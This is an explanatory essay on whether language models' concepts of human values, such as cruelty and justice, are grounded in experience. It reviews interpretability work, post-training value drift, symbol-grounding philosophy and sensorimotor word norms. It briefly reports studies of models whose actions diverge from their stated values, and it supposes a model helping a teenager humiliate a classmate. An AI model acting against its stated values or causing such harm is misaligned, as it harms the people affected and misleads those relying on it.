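# Grounding AI Systems' Concepts of Human Values in the Structure of Experience

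## How a language model learns a value word

A value concept, such as cruelty, fairness or bravery, is a representation that a person or machine uses to judge something good or bad in some respect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their value concepts almost entirely from text. People learn theirs from words too, but also from pain, comfort, anger and their dealings with each other.

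Children learn simpler value words before they learn "cruel". They say "good", "bad", "naughty" and "nice" at 19 to 22 months, according to the research that *Generalizing across moral sub-domains* reviews, and they start applying "good" and "bad" to moral matters by 30 months. In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyzed about a million utterances between English-speaking children aged one to six and their caretakers. At age one, words about care and harm made up more than 95% of the children's moral language, and the two-year-olds' moral words included "help", "hug", "safe" and "hurt". One adult in the transcripts asks, "you wouldn't hurt Adam would you". The child who hears this has been hurt before, has probably hurt somebody, and may well be able to see Adam. From around age three, children protest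 spontaneously when one person harms another, as *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* recounts. So when an adult tells such a child that it is cruel to pull the cat's tail, the child already has many experiences to connect the word to.

A language model's training text includes the word "cruel" in novels, court reports, arguments about zoos and complaints about the weather. The model learns the word only from the words around it, without access to the animals or events they describe.

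The contrast is a bit less sharp than this suggests, because the words children hear carry a good deal of moral information by themselves. Ramezani and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (some versions add liberty). They trained simple classifiers on sentences spoken by children and their caretakers, without faces, gestures or tone of voice. The classifiers then sorted adults' tweets, Reddit comments and everyday social rules by foundation better than chance.

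Still, the child has something the model lacks, and the difference may matter. Parts of human experience such as bodily feeling, emotion, action and social contact seem to give a value word its point. Can a concept learned from text have ties to these, and would a system with such ties have to feel anything itself? Researchers call such a tie grounding, a term with several senses.

### Prediction and context

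A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. This process repeats an enormous number of times and doesn't require anyone to label anything as cruel or kind.

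The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it computes another list that summarises the text so far. To score a candidate token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. If the text so far is "He laughed while the dog starved. He was", and "cruel" scores 2 and "kind" scores 0, the model gives "cruel" about 7.4 times the probability of "kind".

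This arithmetic pushes similar words together. If "cruel" and "brutal" are about equally likely after almost any text, their embeddings must give nearly the same score with nearly every summary, which generally requires the embeddings to be close to each other. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proved a theorem that makes this precise. Wang measures how far apart the contexts of two tokens are with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. When the model predicts well, the distance between two embeddings gives lower and upper bounds on the distance between their contexts. Both bounds loosen by an error term, which is the square root of the prediction error divided by the frequency of the rarer token, so they are tighter for "cruel" than for the rarer "pitiless". The theorem ignores errors that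 come from finite data. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between embedding distance and difference in context was 0.79.

Opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" fit many of the same slots ("she was ___ to the dog"), so a model that looked only at the nearest few words would have trouble telling them apart. The wider context distinguishes them better, such as whether the dog was whimpering or wagging its tail two sentences earlier.

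Much of this structure is present in counts of which words appear near which. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers, learn from those counts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compared such counts with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind and subkind. Words close together in WordNet appeared near each other more often than usual, and this effect fell quickly towards zero as the distance in WordNet grew. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traced geometric patterns in both the older methods and transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to such counts. The patterns persisted when the counts were heavily altered, apparently because they depend on many words together. If that holds for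 value words, the position of "cruel" depends on its relations to many other words, and a few odd uses will not move it far.

Keeping track of people also helps a model predict text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. A model that represents the character's state should therefore predict the next line better. The same presumably goes for cruelty, since some continuations become much more likely once a character has shown a cruel streak.

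### What later training adds

After this stage, a model continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, again by prediction. In preference optimisation, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. One common version first trains a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how much the language model changes.

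Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to track the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Most of the change happened during fine-tuning, and it happened quickly. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on synthetic instructions moved it towards supporting immigration instead. Training on standard preference data then had little effect on the models' stances, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Preference optimisation could reshape a model's stances when Bhatia and colleagues built artificial data in which the two answers differed in values.

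It also matters whose answers go in. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, mixed the survey answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions and trained models on the mixtures. On questions that the training covered, the models came out more lopsided than their data. (Having the model reason before it answered brought it roughly back in line with the mixture.)

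These experiments measure which side a model takes, but don't show whether its concept of harm or fairness has changed. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Concept Alignment* that training on human ratings acts on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how the resulting changes affect the model's concepts.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of seven models before and after this later training. In all seven, training on prediction alone had already produced internal differences between text about each of five moral foundations and text about social convention, though the smallest difference was only 0.16 of a standard deviation. Later training increased the difference for care in one Llama model and reduced all five differences in one Qwen model. So later training seems to change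 moral concepts that the model already had, in ways that depend on how the developer trains it.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. These lists are called activations, and each defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, with activations from text that involves the concept lying further along the direction than activations from text that does not.

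A toy case with three numbers shows how this works. Suppose the activations for a set of sentences about cruelty average (4, 2, 5), and those for a matched set of harmless sentences average (1, 2, 1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now take a new sentence with activation (3, 1, 4). Its projection onto the direction is

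0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0.

A second sentence, with activation (1, 4, −0.5), projects to 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average cruel sentence projects to 6.4 and the average harmless one to 1.4, so the first new sentence looks cruel and the second harmless. Yu and colleagues found their moral directions by subtracting averages in this way.

The other common method is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum separates the two kinds of sentence. The weights, scaled to length one, also give a direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one probe for each of six moral foundations. The six directions were distinct but related. Their average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was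 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so the exact angles may not be reliable.

A probe can succeed just by detecting surface features, such as violent vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check for this problem, they took a message about taking Tylenol and changed only the dose. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. The wording was otherwise identical, so the probe must have been responding to what the dose meant.

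A good probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the model's behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. In the toy case, adding five times the direction to the harmless sentence gives (4, 4, 3.5), which projects to 5.2, so the rest of the network receives an activation that resembles a cruel sentence's along that direction. Ablation removes the direction. Subtracting 5.0 times the direction from the cruel sentence leaves (0, 1, 0), which projects to zero. If either change alters the model's behaviour, the behaviour depended on that direction.

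Steering works quite well on moral concepts. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along each of five moral directions, and in 68 of the 70 combinations the answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Reblitz-Richardson cites a precedent for ablation in 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who reduced gender bias in word embeddings by projecting out a gender direction.

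A single direction may represent several things at once, and sparse autoencoders are used to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. In the definition given in *LangFIR* (2026), an encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero to get a strength for each feature. A decoder then adds up the features' directions, weighted by strength, to rebuild the original activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. The resulting features are much easier to interpret than the language model's individual units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

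When Yu and colleagues applied this to care in a Llama model, they found separate clusters of features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Another language model wrote the feature descriptions and people checked them, so the labels are somewhat uncertain. But the features do affect behaviour. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features that best matched a foundation changed the questionnaire answers more than steering with the whole direction.

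### Knowing, acting and feeling

Even if results like these show that a model knows what people mean by "cruel," they don't show that it avoids cruelty or feels anything.

People often understand a value without acting on it. A con artist, for example, knows what "honest" means. Language models can also act inconsistently with the values they state. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six language models stated with the actions they chose in concrete situations, and found substantial gaps that varied with the value, the culture and the topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found a mismatch between their stated values and the dialogue they wrote, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. A gap like this does not show whether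 the model understood the value and failed to apply it, or had only a shallow grasp of the value to begin with.

Whether a model feels anything is harder to determine, and steering experiments do not answer the question. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude with the "hostile" direction while it processed the description of an activity lowered its preference for that activity, and steering with the "blissful" direction raised it. An emotion concept can therefore change what a model does, but they state that this does not imply any subjective experience. They also found that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's. They found no persistent activity that would amount to a mood of Claude's own.

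The case for grounding value concepts is mainly about knowledge, which matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A system told to avoid harm acts on its own concept of harm. If that concept covered little besides injuries, the system could follow its instructions and still help a teenager humiliate a classmate. Rane and colleagues argue that concepts have to match before values can, but alignment research has put little effort into defining those values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

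Developers sometimes deliberately leave the definition of a value word to ordinary usage. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that an ethical term generally means whatever it normally means in that context. They also expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because it was trained on so much human text. When the document uses a word like "harm", whatever the model learned about the word from that text therefore becomes part of the instruction.

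## What it means for a concept to be grounded

In the broadest sense, grounding is a connection between a symbol or internal state and something other than more symbols. The modern debate started with Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which describes someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each word the learner looks up leads only to more unfamiliar words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually manage it by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language.

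Harnad's target was the symbolic AI of the time, which stored knowledge as strings of symbols and worked on them with explicit rules. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A purely symbolic system handles its symbols only by their shape.
2. The shapes are arbitrary. Nothing about the letters in "horse" connects them to horses.
3. The system can therefore connect a symbol only to other symbols.
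4. Connections to other symbols give a symbol meaning only if some of those others already have meaning.
5. People can interpret the symbols, but that meaning comes from the people, as it does when they read a book.
6. So the symbols have no meaning of their own, and a system whose symbols do have meaning must connect some of them to something that is not a symbol.

People who think a word's relations to other words can fix its meaning reject the fourth premise. Those who think language models are indirectly connected to the world, through the people who wrote the text, mostly dispute the third.

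Harnad suggests connecting symbols to the senses. People can tell two horses apart and also recognise both as horses. He explains these abilities with two kinds of inner representation. An iconic representation is a sort of copy of the shape that a horse casts on the retina, and comparing these copies lets a person judge how alike two horses look. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" attaches to the categorical representation. Harnad thought that neural networks might be good at learning such features.

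"Justice" is harder to ground than "horse" because nobody can see justice, and a rigged trial may look just like a fair one to people watching it. A theory of grounding that worked for "horse" but failed for "justice" would be of little use for value concepts, so "justice" is a good test.

### Defining some words from others

According to Harnad, only some words need their own connection to the senses. People can use those words to learn others from descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Someone who can recognise horses and knows what "young" means can learn "foal" without ever seeing a foal. This is indirect grounding, and it can continue for many steps, as words learned from descriptions are used to describe further words.

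According to Harnad's blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a study of dictionaries by his group (Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2016) found that around 1,000 directly grounded words can be enough for someone to learn all the other words in the dictionary through definitions alone.

To see what "enough" means here, start with a set of words that someone already understands. Add every word whose definition uses only words in the set, and keep repeating this with the larger set. The starting set is enough if every word eventually gets in. Only circular definitions can prevent this. Take a tiny dictionary with three entries:

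- unjust: not fair
- fair: without cheating
- cheat: to take more than is fair

If a reader knows words such as "not" and "take" but not "fair", "cheat" or "unjust", definitions alone won't teach them these three words, because "fair" is defined using "cheat", and both "cheat" and "unjust" are defined using "fair". Learning "unjust" directly doesn't help, because neither of the other definitions uses it. But a child who has learned to recognise cheating, perhaps from a brother who takes two turns at a board game, can learn "fair" from its definition and then "unjust". Learning "fair" directly would also work. In general, a starting set is enough if it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions, and a minimal grounding set is the smallest such set.

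Different people can start from different sets. Harnad uses this to explain how Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from very early in life, could learn from what sighted people said. She had enough other direct experience to understand their words.

By the same reasoning, a value word might be grounded through the words that define it. A rough definition of "cruel" might be "causing pain to someone and enjoying it, or not caring". If "pain", "enjoy" and "care" are tied to experience, "cruel" can be tied to it through them, and a system would not need a special ability to sense cruelty. "Justice" might be grounded through words like "share", "promise", "blame" and "the same".

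A count of dictionary words shows that the words can be defined, but not that someone who had only the definitions would use the words well. Every circle of definitions also needs at least one word that is grounded in some other way. If "good", "right" and "ought" can only be defined in terms of each other, words for pain and sharing won't be enough, and at least one of the three must be grounded directly. Philosophers have long argued about whether "good" can be defined without other value words.

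On Harnad's view, a model trained only on text can't ground "justice" because it hasn't directly connected even one of the 1,000 words to what it refers to, despite having the whole dictionary and far more text. Harnad would expect a robot to do better if it could learn by itself to recognise and handle the things its words refer to, even if it had a very unfamiliar kind of body.

### Can a model trained only on text refer to anything?

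Harnad's 1990 argument doesn't quite fit language models, because the lists of numbers they compute with are not arbitrary. Words with similar uses get similar lists. (Harnad also did not count neural networks as symbol systems at the time.) Still, a list's resemblance to other lists does not obviously connect it to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière named this updated version of the problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

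In a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages, and a superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to questions like that, so a good answer evidently doesn't settle whether its words refer to anything.

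Part of the difficulty is that people use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as "Paris" connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word's representation to representations of sensing and moving. For "football", these might include the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
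- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for example when one asks the other to rephrase.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, such as the medical rules that a diagnosis program looks up.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four connect a representation to another representation, whether a memory of kicking or an entry in a database, and that one needs a connection to the world just as much. (They make a partial exception for logical words such as "and", which may have no meaning beyond the inferences they allow.)

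One proposal is to ground value words through experience-linked components, which are measurable parts of a word's meaning that relate to sensing, acting, bodily feeling, emotion or social contact. These components mostly fall under sensorimotor grounding or something close to it. So if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model could have a rich set of them for "cruel" without referring to cruelty, or refer to cruelty without having any.

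Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of representation. The first is that an internal state carries information about something because of a causal link with it. For example, some cells in the visual cortex become active when there is an edge in view, so their activity carries information about edges. This condition isn't enough, because smoke carries information about fire in the same way but doesn't represent anything. The second condition is that the state has the function of carrying this information, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so and the system uses it. Smoke can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function. The edge cells do have one, so they misrepresent what is in view when an optical illusion activates them and there is no edge.

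A text-trained model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet they can still talk about it. The second condition is harder to meet, because training on prediction seems to select only for getting the next word right.

Their main argument is that training on human preferences changes this. Suppose raters rank pairs of answers only by how true they are, and developers train the model to prefer the truer ones. The training strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers, and it does so because of how those states relate to the facts. The states therefore acquire the function of tracking the facts, though the model can still make mistakes. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a small final step made the difference between meaning and no meaning, when it isn't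 what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and ability are separate matters, and that quite simple animals have internal states with meaning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that prediction can sometimes be enough for grounding. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, developed an internal record of which squares were "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed a square in this record, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. But games have fixed rules and a small number of possible states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold only in limited domains. It therefore seems unlikely to cover concepts such as cruelty and justice.

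On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. CLIP connects words to images, but its training rewards it only for matching pictures with captions. SayCan connects a language model to a robot by having the model break instructions into steps. The language model's training did not depend on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. A body can contribute if success in the world shapes the model itself. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement together.

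Their emphasis on history has an odd consequence, which they accept. If someone filled an untrained model with random numbers that happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would behave identically, but only the trained model's states would refer to anything. So referential grounding in this sense can't by itself make a model better at applying the word "cruel", although the history that produces the grounding might.

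Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people learn notions such as "democracy" from one another. The same is presumably true of "justice", but it is less clear what a model's concept of justice would be about if selection fixed its content. When raters reward true answers about uranium, facts about uranium settle which answers are true. But when they reward an answer for calling a trial unjust, they could be responding to real injustice, to their society's idea of injustice or merely to a persuasive paragraph, and the model's state would be about something different in each case. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more general worry that a model's representations may have content partly or wholly alien to human concepts. That could be as bad for alignment as having no content.

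### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023), published in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, replies directly to these arguments. Cojocariu points out that the theories behind them come from work on animals. A frog has cells that respond to flies, and frogs whose cells fired at shadows went hungry. The same frog represents the fly and either eats it or starves. With a language model, these roles are divided between the rater and the model. A rater who has experienced fire reads two paragraphs about it and prefers one, and only the preference reaches the model. So the model gets its connection to the world through the raters, and training selects for acceptable language.

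Cojocariu also thinks the order of learning matters. A child first encounters dogs, then attaches the word "dog" to them, and later learns to use the word in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". A language model starts with the general statements and, according to Cojocariu, cannot work backwards to the encounters. Cojocariu thinks adding a camera would not change this, and on that point agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière.

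*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) supports the objection about raters. It argues that the internal states of a model trained on prediction represent word statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, though it adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand things about it. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad makes the related complaint that people can learn about uranium from others because they have already grounded enough of the words in the explanation themselves, whereas a text-only model has not.

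Coelho Mollo and Millière give a partial answer, that the model's dependence on people explains how its states come to refer and doesn't show that they fail to. This seems right. Cojocariu compares a model to a map drawn from other maps, but such a map is still a map of the country, and it can be wrong about where the river is. The blog post concedes, however, that complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. A system with that dependence can't correct its errors by observing the world itself.

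Cojocariu's other main claim is that no test in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language, and that better tools for examining a model's internal states would not help. This is harder to accept, partly because Cojocariu's own best example counts against it. In the example, settlers on Mars bring a model trained on Earth. Their use of "outside", "heavy" and "fresh air" soon changes, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. If so, the settlers could discover the difference by talking to the model. They could also tell it that it was on Mars, which would probably fix much of the problem.

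So the example describes a test, which is to change the world while the training text stays the same and see whether the concept still applies correctly. This is similar in spirit to the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal for testing grounding empirically. No conversation could reveal grounding in Cojocariu's own sense, which consists in an organism's lived encounters with the world, or grounding on the stronger view that meaning requires consciousness. But a difference that never showed up in anything a model did would matter little for whether people could rely on its concept of cruelty.

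Cojocariu's worked examples include dogs, fire and heaviness, but it isn't obvious what encounter would correspond to "justice". The most likely candidates are particular episodes, such as getting a smaller slice or taking the blame for something a sister did. Borrowing the concept from human raters may be less of a problem for justice than for fire. Fire burns regardless of what raters believe about it, whereas many philosophers doubt that justice is independent of human judgement in the same way, and even those who think it is have to rely on people's judgement to find out about it. A model that tracked human beliefs about justice would therefore be tracking roughly the right thing. But raters see only text, such as a description of a dismissal, and never meet the worker, so the model may learn what sounds just in a paragraph.

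### Meaning from a word's role

Perhaps "justice" doesn't need to refer to anything in the world to have a meaning. According to inferential-role semantics, a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences. The easiest case is "and", which doesn't refer to anything we could point at. Someone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and who joins two statements with "and" when both are true, understands the word.

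The case for extending this to ordinary words is quite strong. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both phrases long before they knew this, so there must be more to meaning than reference. "Unicorn" refers to nothing, yet everyone understands it. Someone who knows that Thursday comes after Wednesday and before Friday, and that a meeting on Thursday is a day later than one on Wednesday, knows nearly everything there is to know about "Thursday". If reference is neither enough for meaning nor always necessary, the obvious candidate for the rest is the word's role. And a model that predicts text well has to learn a lot about which statements follow from which.

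Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this line of thought to language models in 2022. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite them for the point that a space with many dimensions can capture many kinds of similarity between words at once, some of which plausibly reflect the words' roles in inference. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think the theory works for only a small set of words, such as the logical ones.

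"Justice" fits this theory much better than it fits the account Harnad gave of "horse". If a court punishes someone it knows to be innocent, that is unjust. If two people did the same work and one got half the pay, someone should explain the difference. An injustice gives the victim grounds to complain and perhaps a claim to compensation. A person who could draw these inferences would know a great deal about justice, and language models can draw them.

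But the inferences have to start with someone noticing that the two people did the same work, or that the defendant was somewhere else that night. They also lead beyond language to action, when people protest, apologise or pay the money back. A text-only model learns about these observations and actions only from descriptions. This matters less for a system that answers questions about written cases than for one that has to notice an injustice nobody has mentioned.

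Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, apply a similar view to values. In their relational theory, a concept consists of everything a thing signifies and everything that signifies it. The concept of fairness includes impartiality, reward for effort and a standard for judging behaviour, among other things. A child picks up norms from the people around it, learns to see effort as deserving a reward, and gradually associates such ideas with the word "fairness". When the child shouts "That's unfair!", it invokes all of them. What the child then says and does helps shape what fairness means in that society.

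Pock and colleagues call values "social objects". No one person decides what "fairness" means, and its meaning includes the disagreements of everyone who has used the word. They argue that all human text, taken together, is a very good model of this shared system of meaning, so a language model that approximates the text already grasps morality "in concept" before developers train it to behave well. Having a body might even hinder this understanding, because a body ties its owner to one point of view. They suspect that training on human ratings mostly narrows what the model has learned to the idiosyncratic values of the people training it.

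Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, but it fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that models already draw moral distinctions after pretraining alone. Much of the conclusion follows from the definition, however. If the concept of fairness is just a set of relations, and most of those relations are in text, then a model trained on text can have most of the concept. In their theory, though, the relations hold between experiences, and can be as basic as an animal taking a loud noise as a sign of a threat. A child who shouts "That's unfair!" connects the word to anger and to the sight of someone else's bigger slice. The model gets these connections only where people have written about them.

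A theory that treats every pattern in the text as part of the concept also makes it difficult to identify a model's mistakes. Pock and colleagues imagine a model whose answer treats helping a friend spread fake news as acceptable. They suggest that before correcting the model, people might read this answer as evidence of a moral system that exists in society. That could be a useful way to study a society, but a developer needs to be able to say that a model has misunderstood fairness.

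Text also doesn't represent everyone. Pock and colleagues point out that cultures with strong oral traditions are often missing from the data, so their part in the history of a word like "fairness" gets lost. They consider this a good reason for some further training.

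## The parts of word meaning that are tied to experience

Psychologists have tried harder to measure sensorimotor grounding, the connection between a word and representations of sensing and moving, than any other kind. Much of their work follows Lawrence Barsalou, who proposed in 1999 that people think about things partly with the same brain systems they use to perceive and handle them. Psychologists call this general view grounded cognition. On the older view, the brain turns experience into a separate code that isn't tied to any particular sense.

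*Effects of Emotional and Sensorimotor Knowledge in Semantic Processing* (Newcombe, Campbell and colleagues, 2012) describes how experience is supposed to become part of a word's meaning. When a child strokes a cat, brain areas for sight, touch and movement are active together, and each keeps a trace of its own activity. The word "cat" later reactivates some of these traces, which Barsalou calls simulation. The simulation is only partial, so a person can understand a sentence about cats without feeling fur. It can also bring back some of the setting, such as the sofa the cat was on.

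Abstract words such as "justice" are hard for this theory to explain too. Barsalou argues that their meaning draws on whole situations, including other people and the person's own thoughts and feelings. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) suggest in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* that "justice" might bring back a court hearing where one side leaves elated and the other crushed. In 2009, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues proposed that every word draws on both experience and language, but that concrete words depend more on sensing and acting, and abstract words more on emotion and language. On this view, "cruelty" would be tied to experience largely through emotion.

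Newcombe and colleagues tested this with 200 abstract and 200 concrete nouns. Thirty students pressed a key whenever a noun was abstract. They were faster and more accurate with abstract nouns that other students said easily evoke emotional experience (words like "relief"). This held after the researchers controlled for how common each word was, how early people learn it and several other factors. But the students were judging abstractness, so if people treat emotion as a sign that a word is abstract, it would speed up their answers without being part of what the word means.

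### Asking people to rate words

If grounded cognition is right, researchers should be able to describe a word by how much each kind of experience contributes to its meaning (its experience-linked components). In 2016 the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published ratings of 535 words on 65 attributes, which they chose to match what is known about the brain's systems. Raters judged how strongly each attribute, such as colour, temperature or fear, figured in a word's meaning.

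*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) used fewer dimensions and far more words. About 3,500 people rated 39,707 words and two-word phrases, roughly the vocabulary of an adult English speaker. They judged, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly), how much they experience each concept by seeing, hearing, touching, smelling, tasting or feeling sensations inside the body. In separate sessions, they judged how much they experience it by acting with the hands and arms, feet and legs, torso, mouth and throat, or the rest of the head. Each word's profile consists of its eleven average ratings. For example, "account" is low on all six senses, while "echo" is high on just one.

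Lynott and colleagues asked about each sense separately because people in earlier studies who rated sensory experience in general tended to neglect hearing, taste and touch.

Interoception, the sensation of things inside the body such as heartbeat, hunger and nausea, seems especially relevant to value words. Lynott and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was stronger for abstract words such as "serenity" than for concrete ones such as "banjo", and particularly important for emotions such as fear. *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge* (2026) reports average interoception ratings of 57 for emotional abstract concepts, 41 for philosophical ones and 13 for man-made objects. So even philosophical words seem to have some connection to the body, at least when people are asked to rate it.

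The Lancaster norms don't cover how words relate to emotion or to other people, but other researchers have measured both. Two common emotional dimensions are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) and arousal (how calming or exciting it is). In *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether people typically use a word to speak about positive or negative emotions, and whether they use it for something exciting. Socialness ratings measure how much a word relates to interaction between people. In *The Flexible Role of Social Experience in the Processing of Abstract Concepts*, "honor" is among the more social abstract words and "miracle" is among the less social ones.

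*Quantifying the Multidimensionality of Abstract Concepts* (Borsa, Arioli and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 807 abstract Italian nouns on eight dimensions, one of them moral. Raters used a scale from 1 to 7, and a dimension counted as relevant to a word if its average rating was above 3.5. The moral dimension was relevant to 321 words. About half of these (166) had exactly the same set of relevant dimensions: moral, social, introspective (to do with inner experience) and mental-state (to do with beliefs, desires and intentions). Only 9% of all the words had a single relevant dimension. Borsa and colleagues point out that "meeting" and "crime" are both potentially social, but morality matters much more to "crime".

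However, a high moral rating is weaker evidence that a word's meaning is tied to experience than a high touch rating is. People can know that "crime" is a moral word without having experienced a crime, so ratings of social and moral relevance may partly measure which topics a word belongs to.

A single profile also averages over a word's meanings, even when they have little in common, as with "fair" in "a fair price", "fair hair" and "a village fair". *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) deals with this by having people rate ambiguous words in sentences, such as "He saw the furry bat", so that each use gets its own profile.

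### Comparing three value words

Wingfield and Connell (2022), in *Sensorimotor distance*, turned the Lancaster profiles into a measure of how similar any two words are. They treat each profile as an arrow in an eleven-dimensional space and compute the cosine similarity of two arrows:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching ratings) ÷ (length of first profile × length of second profile)

The length of a profile is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings. (Wingfield and Connell report distances, which are 1 minus the similarity.)

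The ratings below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and cover only four of the eleven dimensions.

| Word (illustrative ratings) | Inside the body | Sight | Hearing | Hands and arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruelty | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| courage | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| fairness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The profiles of "cruelty" and "courage" both have length 5, and that of "fairness" has length 3. For "cruelty" and "courage", the products add up to 8 + 8 + 1 + 4 = 21, so the similarity is 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84. For "cruelty" and "fairness" it is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80, and for "courage" and "fairness" it is 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67.

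By this measure, courage is more like cruelty than like fairness. This makes some sense as a comparison of how courage and cruelty look and feel, since both often involve a racing heart and fighting. But the measure is useless as a guide to values, because none of the four numbers measures whether something is good or bad.

Suppose we add a column for valence, from −5 to 5, and score "cruelty" −4 and the other two words 4. This one extra dimension reverses the order of the similarities. The similarity of "courage" and "fairness" rises to 0.81, while that of "cruelty" drops to 0.12 with "courage" and −0.12 with "fairness".

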